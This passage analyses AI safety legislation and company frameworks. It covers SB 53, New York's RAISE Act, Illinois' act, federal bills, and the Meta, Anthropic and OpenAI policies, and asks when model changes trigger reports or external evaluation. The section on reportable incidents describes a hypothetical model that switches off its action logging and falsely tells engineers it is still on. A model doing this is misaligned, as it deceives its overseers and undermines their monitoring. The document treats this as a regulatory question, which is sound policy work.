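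Two companies could therefore treat the same change differently and both comply. Suppose that Wren, the invented model, is above California's compute threshold. If the company's framework defines a substantial modification as a certain amount of further training, the June update needs no report, because the company added tools and inference compute but did hardly any training. If the framework defines it as a five-point rise on any test of dangerous capabilities, the update needs a report, because every cyber score rose by more than that.

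A large developer must comply with its own framework, so its definition binds it until it changes the framework. It can do this at any time, and could loosen its criteria shortly before a major update, but it must publish any "material modification" with a justification within 30 days.

In the July draft, the same phrase also applied to testing. According to the Assembly committee, developers would have had to explain when a model had been modified enough for them to "conduct additional assessments" as well as publish a report. The enacted law mentions only disclosures, so whether a modified model undergoes new tests, internal or external, depends on what the developer commits to in its framework.

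The rule doesn't always cover changes that other companies make. New York's law has the same reporting duty, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them aren't frontier developers. If such a company gives a model powerful new tools, the model's risks may change greatly without anyone having to report it.

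### When deception becomes a reportable incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Only this kind can require a report before anybody has been hurt, so the qualifier determines whether developers must report near misses to California.

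The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law doesn't specify how large an increase in risk must be to count as material, or what baseline to measure it from. A catastrophic risk is already a "material" risk by definition, so the clause requires a material increase in a material risk.

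"Demonstrates" is ambiguous too. A model fixing a bug for its developer's engineers might switch off a program that logs its actions and then falsely report that the logging is still on. The missing logs would be very unlikely to lead to a catastrophe, so on one reading the incident wouldn't materially increase any risk. But it would be evidence that the model is willing to deceive its supervisors, and a sensible engineer would think the model more dangerous than before, so on a second reading the company should report the incident. The second reading fits the word "demonstrates" better and is more useful to the state, but a company that wanted to avoid a report could defend the first.

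The July draft had no such qualifier, so any deception of this kind outside a test counted as an incident. That rule could have flooded the state with trivial reports, since models sometimes make false claims about their own work. The drafters could have dealt with this by listing examples or by asking for a brief monthly count of minor cases. Instead, they added a qualifier that leaves companies to judge which cases must be reported, and the state won't see the cases they exclude.

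### Outside evaluators in SB 53 and its drafts

SB 53 mentions outside evaluators in two places. A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of its safeguards, and must state in its transparency reports how far such evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first provision a "self-described policy commitment" rather than an audit mandate.

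The commitment can still have legal force. If a company promises in its framework that outsiders will test every model above some level of capability, and then skips the test, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A company that promised nothing faces no such risk, which gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. The penalty is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be liable.

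Earlier versions of California's legislation went further. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to assess their models and put safeguards in place before release, subject to third-party auditing. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of catastrophic harm. Its successor, SB 53, was narrower, but in July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed adding yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

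By September, the bill no longer included the audits. The same committee's *SB 53* analysis for 11 September lists their removal first among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

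The audit duty that California removed from SB 53 would have required auditors to check each year whether a company followed its own safety protocol, regardless of how much risk its models posed. No version of the bill required an external evaluation when risk rose by a material amount.

### Illinois, New York and two other California bills

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, repeats California's "foreseeable and material risk", "substantially modified" and "materially increased", again without defining them. It also revives the audit requirement, so from 2028 each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The requirement depends on the developer's size and the date, so no one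 has to judge a model's risk first.

The audit nevertheless adds an outside check on judgements of materiality, which California lacks. The auditor must decide whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act, which covers the framework and the transparency reports, and describe any "material deviations". If a company released a major update without a report, the auditor could ask how it applied its own criteria and disagree with the answer. But the auditor isn't required to test the model, and the duty to report incidents is in Section 15, outside the audit's prescribed scope. An auditor might therefore never review a company's decision that some deception did not "materially" increase risk, except perhaps when checking the company's framework.

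Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of suitable firms. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence the act requires.

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), signed in December 2025, required a yearly compliance audit and prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Crossing that risk threshold triggered a ban on release rather than an evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the act on condition that lawmakers amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version, which she signed in March 2026, drops both the audit requirement and the prohibition.

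New York's final RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and follows California's law closely. It refers to models "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and to "materially increased catastrophic risk", according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The New York State Senate's text requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, whereas California's framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" them.

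Cooley notes that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make rules under the state's act. The office could presumably use that power to explain what a substantial modification is, perhaps with examples.

California's agencies have no comparable power. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that provision. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. This is a good standard, and "substantially modified" would fail it, but the yearly review doesn't cover that phrase.

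Two other California bills from 2025 concern AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and would give developers that chose to obtain a certificate some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. Neither bill makes an increase in a model's risk the trigger for an outside evaluation.

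### Whether legislators should define the words

The best argument for leaving the words undefined is that nobody yet knows the right definition. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes this as an "evidence dilemma": legislators who act too early may entrench bad policies, and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53, on their account, relies on companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws. (One of the writers has since joined the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

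This argument is partly convincing for "substantially modified". If the legislature had written a number into the law in 2025, such as a ten-point rise on a named benchmark, that threshold could have become useless once most models scored near 100%. Regulators can instead compare the criteria that several companies publish and later adopt the best. Mistakes also do fairly little harm as long as the consequence is a published report. A company that reports too many updates wastes some staff time, whereas unnecessary external evaluations would take up weeks of scarce experts' time.

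It has less force for "materially increased". Companies publish their frameworks, but not a list of the incidents they decided were immaterial, so a regulator can't learn from those decisions. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. They treat the level of detail in frameworks as something the state has yet to decide.

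Critics object that the approach relies much more on trust than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The undefined words make enforcement even harder. To show that a company broke the law by not reporting an update, the attorney general would first have to learn about the update, then show that it was substantial, probably using the company's own criteria and test results.

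SB 53 protects employees who disclose a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it exists. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An employee deciding whether to come forward could rely on a breach of the company's published criteria, but would have to guess how a court would read a word the law leaves undefined.

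Legislators could keep the flexibility and remove much of the uncertainty by setting a minimum. For example, they could leave "substantially modified" undefined but specify that it always includes new tools that let a model act on the internet, or a rise in measured capability above a set margin. They could also require companies to record the updates and incidents they judged immaterial, with reasons, for an auditor to sample. Keeping this record would take little work, and without it Illinois' auditors may struggle to find the cases that a company misjudged.

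### Federal proposals and the White House accord

The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. The White House accord of September is also voluntary, and a company could meet its "auditor or evaluator" pledge by having its paperwork checked every year, without ever letting an outsider test a model.

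The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would give outsiders a stronger role. According to Sexton, the government would license private "independent verification organisations" to check AI companies' safety claims and procedures. If one of these organisations determined that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

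The bill reverses the order of the sample clause, so the outside check comes first and a finding of risk leads to government action. This avoids the clause's circularity, because the people making the finding would already have looked at the company's evidence. However, "imminent" is a demanding qualifier. A model could pose a large risk that was not imminent, for instance because a terrorist group would need two years to build a weapon the model had helped to design.

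Sexton objects that neither this bill nor the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. He wants a mandatory, independent evaluation of every new frontier model before launch, as the US has for cars, medicines and nuclear technology. A model that failed couldn't be released. Models would be covered based on how much training they had and what they can do, and a developer couldn't avoid evaluation by arguing that its new model was only slightly riskier than the last.

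He considers two ways to run such a system. The federal testing centre, CAISI, could make the decisions and would have easier access to classified information, but government agencies can be slow, and a White House could use the power for political ends. Licensed private organisations might be faster and more independent of politicians, but the companies they judged would be paying them.

Mandatory vetting would remove the need to show added risk, but it would require many more evaluations from a field that already struggles to do its current ones. Some judgements of materiality would remain. Sexton wants safety evaluations to continue after release, but the decision on whether to allow a release applies to a "new" model. A developer could present a large change as an update to a model that had already passed, and somebody would then have to decide how much change makes a model new.

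## When AI companies say they will bring in outside evaluators

American law mostly lets developers decide when a changed model needs a new evaluation and whether outsiders should take part. Developers explain how they will decide in their published safety frameworks. Meta promises to involve outside experts "where appropriate" but sets no condition that would require it to. Anthropic has set such a condition, but it is narrow, and according to Anthropic, its newest model had still not met it in November 2026.

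### Meta's discretion

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, a sequence of steps that could end in catastrophe.

For each new model, Meta picks a group of comparable models and tests the new one against expectations during training. Some results automatically trigger harder tests. In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges, where the model must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. If the model's success rate over ten attempts is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower and doesn't have to test further. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta must run more realistic tests, and until it finishes them it treats the model as high-risk and does not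 deploy it. This trigger is more sensitive than it sounds because a model with only a 13% chance of solving each challenge on a single try would reach 75% over ten independent tries (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75).

Meta specifies to the percentage point when harder internal tests are due, but it has no comparable rule for when to involve outsiders. External experts join its risk assessments "where appropriate" and its red-teaming exercises (simulated attacks) "when appropriate". Its firmest wording is in a footnote, which says that its workshops for identifying new dangers will "necessarily" involve government officials for certain risks, because they have the specific knowledge required. But the workshops produce threat scenarios and ideas for tests, and participants do not have to test any particular model. Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign each model's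 risk level, and either can approve its release.

Meta publishes a "preparedness report" with each frontier release. An updated model needs a new report mainly when the update involved a substantial increase in computing resources, the model crossed a risk threshold, or significant changes "materially increase" its dangerous capabilities. Meta's examples of such changes include tools for running code, so the June update to Wren, the invented model, would need a report if Meta considered its gains material. Meta presumes that a "non-material" modification leaves the risk level unchanged, even if it increases dangerous capabilities. Meta compares an update's computing resources with those of the last version that had a published report, so a developer can't avoid a new report by dividing one large increase into several small ones, but it names no such baseline for capabilities.

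A new report doesn't require new outside testing either, but it must describe the access Meta gave external evaluators, so readers can learn whether there were any. Meta correctly adds that the wider community can inspect a model independently once its weights are released, but by then anyone can download it. The EU Code, which makes outside testing the default, doesn't limit Meta's discretion over testing either, since Meta isn't listed as a signatory.

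### When the industry thinks outsiders are useful

The Frontier Model Forum comes closest to explaining what "appropriate" means. In its view, the right kind of outside assessment depends on how close a model is to a capability threshold, how the developer will deploy it, what expertise the developer has in-house, and which risks are most concerning.

For a model far from any threshold, the Forum thinks "targeted confirmation" may be enough. This means an outsider checks the developer's work, for example by rerunning some tests or examining whether they measure the right thing. For a model near or past a threshold, the Forum suggests that outsiders also apply their own methods. In one of its examples, a model falls just short of a dangerous level of ability at autonomous AI research. Rerunning the tests of that ability would be useful because a small error could change the conclusion.

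If few people will have access to a model, outside testers should imitate skilled attackers who work hard to get round its safeguards. If the model will be widely available, they should also find out what a persistent amateur can achieve. Outside expertise is most useful in highly specialised or classified fields, where a developer may lack the data and knowledge to design good tests.

This is a sensible way to ration scarce evaluators, but it relies on the developer to measure how close the model is to the threshold. If the developer's tests underestimate a model, it will seem far from the threshold and receive only a light outside check. In a 2024 review of its first year under its own policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it make several attempts or reason step by step.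 Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, and it deserves credit for publishing the problem. But a developer that called in outside evaluators only when a model seemed close to the threshold might never discover such a mistake. The developer could reduce this risk by also giving evaluators a few models that it considers safe.

### What makes an external review due at Anthropic

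Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this approach with a more flexible one based on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains what risks its models pose and whether the benefits justify them.

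Under version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It says it will "work toward" regular, public external review of these reports and describes the practice as an experiment. It commits to a review only if a report meets two conditions:

1. The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and development.
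2. The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions because important information is missing.

Unusually many parties can decide that the second condition is met. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer (who runs the policy), the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that helps to oversee the company) judges it to be. The reason for the condition is clear: outsiders need less special access if the public version already contains the important evidence.

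The first condition is harder to defend because it covers only AI research. Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons and for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, but crossing those doesn't trigger an external review. Even if a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on the model without a review.

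The Trust can close this gap because, since April 2026, it has been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report without showing that a model is highly capable or that a redaction matters. This is the broadest trigger in the policy. It depends on the trustees noticing that something needs review, though Anthropic has promised to brief them regularly. The resulting review may also be private.

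### Doubling the rate of AI progress

Much therefore depends on the research threshold. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration seems likely.

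Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the "effective" scale of AI grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it would grow by 9 × 9 = 81, rather than 18. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this, since twice the input doesn't always produce twice the progress.

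In July, Anthropic ruled out a broader reading of the threshold. Suppose progress without AI tools would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year, and the tools kept it at 9. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress compared with having no tools, but the threshold would not be met because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep offsetting the contribution from AI, progress may stay steady instead of running away. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but the same definition also determines when external review is triggered. Outside evaluators could be very useful at a company whose research already depends heavily on AI, whether or not overall progress has sped up.

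Anthropic had also revised this threshold in April, and it admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize". It had similar trouble with an earlier version in February, when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the research threshold but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had therefore committed to writing a report on sabotage risks for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Opus 4.5. This replaced a difficult absolute judgement with an easier comparison to a named model, though what counts as "clearly" exceeding it is still a matter of opinion.

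### Models released between Risk Reports

Anthropic doesn't publish a new Risk Report with every model. Between reports, two situations require it to publish an analysis of an individual model's risks, but neither requires an external review.

| Situation | Condition | What Anthropic publishes | External review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular Risk Report | Every three to six months | A report on all public models and some internal ones | Only if both conditions hold or the Trust requests one |
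| New public model | "Significantly more capable" than all models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model's risks | Not required |
| New internal model | Risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of all such models | An analysis within 30 days of deciding that the condition holds | Not required |

Earlier analyses count towards the baseline even if they appeared only in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. If Anthropic publishes a thorough system card with every model, the baseline rises each time. Small improvements could then add up without triggering an analysis, much as they might under the EU's exemption, though the public would still have the system cards.

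Anthropic's regular Risk Reports eventually cover new models. But a report can describe the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so it could miss a model released four weeks before it came out. If the next report came six months later, the model would have been public for about seven months before a report had to cover it. Any external reviewers would then have 30 days to comment.

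Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and the external reviewers receive it within a week of that. By then, their review can't influence the original decision to release the model. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report.

The reviewers have some independence. The Trust must approve them, and they can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish criticism as long as they don't disclose confidential information. They, rather than Anthropic, also judge whether any redactions in the public version are "material" to their disagreements with the company. But they review a document and don't have to test a model. For testing, Anthropic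 uses outside parties "as appropriate", which gives it the same discretion as Meta. The company also commissions a third party about once a year to audit whether it followed the policy's main procedures.

### METR's review and the threshold in November 2026

For example, in autumn 2026 METR examined the automated research section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), with access to a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But it thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold", which seems to be the research threshold described above.

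Anthropic soon moved closer to that view. In share-offering documents dated 2 November, it warned that it might be approaching the threshold, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Yet in the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

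Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. The difference matters for external review because the policy requires a review when a report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold. On a strict reading, Anthropic could announce that it had met the threshold and then publish a heavily redacted report without a review, because no individual model had crossed it. But the policy also describes the threshold as "intended to reflect" the definition of a highly capable model, which supports the opposite reading. Anthropic could settle this by stating that a review is due once the company has met the threshold in any way.

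Anthropic invited METR before its own trigger was met. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote that the work began earlier in the year because the company expected progress to keep accelerating, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers, and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is better access than the review clause requires, which suggests that a company can do more than it has committed to in writing.

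METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, however, that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought the trade-off was right. He may well be right, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the risks of fast AI research. The public has to trust METR's judgement about the redacted evidence, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's alone.

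Timing is a further weakness. METR published its conclusions about the July models 16 weeks after the date they referred to, and only four days before the date on the Mythos 5.2 system card. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. During such a pause, the rule about internal models becomes the more important one. It applies only once Anthropic has determined that a model's risks significantly exceed earlier ones, and outsiders are unlikely to know about an internal model unless the company tells them.

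### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

Vague conditions are common across the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI risk management. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria for how it identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risks, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement with each of the 780 scores.

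The overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with practices already in use. The gap between the median score and the score for best existing practices was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most had no dedicated executive in charge of risk.

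All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without any measurable conditions, numerical or descriptive. This is a problem for the Frontier Model Forum's approach, in which the main reason to call in outsiders is that a model is close to a threshold. A developer that can't say precisely where its threshold is can't say much about how close a model is to it, and has to judge by impression. A threshold doesn't need a number to avoid this. For example, an outsider could check the description "The model can complete this attack on a defended network without setting off an alert".

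The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues measured companies against a risk management model that one of them had helped develop, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. They scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what companies do, and their study predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers companies' conduct more broadly, with 33 indicators in the edition the study cites, but covers the frameworks themselves in less detail.

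### Whether anyone can break a promise to act "as appropriate"

Developers have good reasons to want some discretion. The Frontier Model Forum points to the small number of qualified evaluators, the lack of technical standards and the cost of repeating complex tests. Anthropic also found that rigid rules could make its own testing worse. Its first policy required an evaluation every three months, which pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months and stopped specifying tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each time. (The revised policy also required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power.)

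The objection to discretionary promises is that nobody can tell when a company has broken one. If Meta releases a model that no outsider has tested, it can say that outside testing wasn't appropriate, and its framework gives critics no standard for disagreeing. Anthropic's old rule set a deadline, and in 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. The delay was trivial and, according to Anthropic, improved the results, but the company could admit to it only because the rule contained a number. The number also let everyone see how much the company relaxed the rule.

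A company can break a promise to use outside evaluators where appropriate. It would do so, for example, if its safety staff concluded that a model needed outside testing and executives refused in order to meet a launch date. But proving this would probably take a whistleblower or a court order. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts under California's law as a violation of a company's own framework.

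Even a precise promise may not be legally enforceable. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with laws such as California's in separate compliance documents, so failing to commission a promised review might not break the law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, has called its compliance framework weaker than the policy and complained that the framework has no binding provisions on internal use of models.

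Companies can also withdraw a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and argues that Anthropic, by adopting the policy, broke promises that many people had relied on. Anthropic's main defence is that a developer that pauses alone may let less careful rivals set the pace. This is a serious argument about pausing, but it only weakly justifies vagueness about outside evaluation, which burdens a developer far less than stopping work.

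Developers could keep their discretion and still let others check how they use it by publishing their reasons whenever they release a frontier model without outside testing. Those reasons might include the lack of a qualified evaluator or test results far below a stated threshold. Meta already promises to describe external evaluators' access in its preparedness reports, so including these reasons would add perhaps a paragraph to each report.

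## The baseline against which added risk is judged

A developer that skips an outside test often justifies this by saying that its new model adds little risk. Whether this is true depends on what it compares the model with. Suppose novices using the new model complete 30% of the steps in a difficult laboratory task. That is 2 percentage points more than with the developer's previous model (28%), 10 points more than with the last model that outsiders evaluated (20%), and 20 points more than with only textbooks and a search engine (10%). Compared with the best model on the market (35%), the new model adds nothing.

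*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference between a model's risk and a baseline, and absolute risk as the model's total risk. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to estimate their absolute probability reliably, but evaluators can run the same test on two models and compare the results.

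### What each baseline catches and misses

The developer's previous model is the most convenient baseline, because the developer already has its test results and full access to it. The UK's AI Security Institute made this kind of comparison in 2024, when it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparing each model with its predecessor catches sudden jumps in risk but misses slow growth. It also misses a dangerous model if the predecessor was at least as dangerous and no outsider had examined it.

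Comparing a model with the last one that outsiders evaluated also catches risk that grows slowly across releases, because the baseline doesn't change until the next external evaluation. The EU's safe reference model is a similar baseline, but outsiders need not have evaluated it. A poor evaluation resets the baseline just as a good one does, so if four days of testing count, a developer could then release several models before needing another evaluation. A drafter would have to specify how thorough an evaluation must be and set a separate baseline for each risk, because testing a model for hacking reveals nothing about its biological capabilities.

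The best model on the market is the right baseline for judging whether a release gives attackers something they can't already get. But under this baseline, a model that only catches up with the leader doesn't trigger external evaluation, even if no outsider has tested the leader.

Developers compare a model with a world without such models by choosing a past date as the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures help with biological weapons against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Comparing against a fixed date counts all the risk that has built up since then. It is less useful for choosing which models to test, because once a company's models have passed the threshold, every later model of similar ability will pass it too. The comparison also becomes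 harder to make each year, because a control group would have to work with the tools of 2021, and ordinary search engines now include AI.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer scores its models on a hypothetical risk index. External evaluators have assessed its current model, which scores 100. Each new release raises the score by 8%, and a rise of 20% triggers a new external evaluation.

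| Release | Risk index | Rise over predecessor | Rise over last evaluated model | Rise over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108.0 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 116.6 | 8% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 126.0 | 8% | 26% (evaluation due) | 26% |
| 4 | 136.0 | 8% | 8% | 36% |
| 5 | 146.9 | 8% | 17% | 47% |
| 6 | 158.7 | 8% | 26% (evaluation due) | 59% |

In this example, each release raises the risk index by 8%, and a rise of 20% above the baseline triggers an external evaluation. If the baseline is the previous release, six releases raise the index by about 59% (1.08⁶ ≈ 1.587) without triggering an evaluation, and the index could keep rising this way indefinitely. If the baseline is the last evaluated model, the third and sixth releases trigger evaluations. This rule also limits how far risk can rise before the next evaluation. A release that doesn't trigger one is less than 20% above the baseline,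 so the release after it can be at most 1.2 × 1.08 ≈ 1.30 times as risky as the last evaluated model.

If added risk is measured from the starting model, every release from the third onwards triggers an evaluation, so the rule no longer saves any work. A drafter could fix this by setting a series of thresholds, such as 120, 140 and 160.

The market baseline has the same flaw as the predecessor baseline, because small increases can accumulate across companies. If two rivals take turns releasing models, each 8% riskier than the other's latest, the index again reaches 159 after six releases, though no release exceeds the market baseline by more than 8%. Comparing each company's models with its own predecessors wouldn't help, because each model is only about 17% riskier than the company's previous one.

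The last externally evaluated model therefore seems the best of the four baselines for deciding when outsiders should look again, because that decision depends on how much has changed since they last looked. It would still be sensible to add a fixed baseline as a check on the total change.

### From open weights to "net new"

Marginal risk became a common idea in AI policy around 2024, during the debate over open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. Critics worried that such a model could help a terrorist. Defenders answered that this mattered only if the model helped more than a closed model or a library would. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to assess that difference. Ziosi and colleagues treat the proposal as an initial framework and the question as still open.

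Asking for evidence of a difference was reasonable, and developers soon wrote the same idea into their own safety policies. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published framework by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon looked for "material" uplift beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search. Those existing tools may or may not include other companies' models.

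Meta's February 2025 framework had the strictest counterfactual test. A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this test would exclude two equally dangerous models released on the same day, because either could enable the catastrophe without the other. Meta's current test, whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, avoids that result.

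OpenAI applies its comparison at an earlier stage, when it decides which kinds of risk to track closely. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It is net new if the outcome can't be achieved with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. OpenAI takes account of scale, cost and who the attacker is, so a risk can be net new even if some actors could already cause the same harm. For example, skilled states could already make biological weapons in 2021, but a novice who could do so with a model's help would be a new risk.

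For each risk it tracks, OpenAI rates a capability "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the main rules apply only to dangers that meet all five criteria. The objection is strongest for the "measurable" criterion, since a danger that nobody can yet measure may be a good reason to bring in outsiders. OpenAI keeps a second list of risks that need more research, which covers some of these cases. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework* confirms that the company will keep using and revising the Preparedness Framework.

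### When a competitor has released a dangerous model

The fixed date in OpenAI's "net new" test prevents the baseline from rising as models improve. But another clause in the same framework lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism within a day of its publication.

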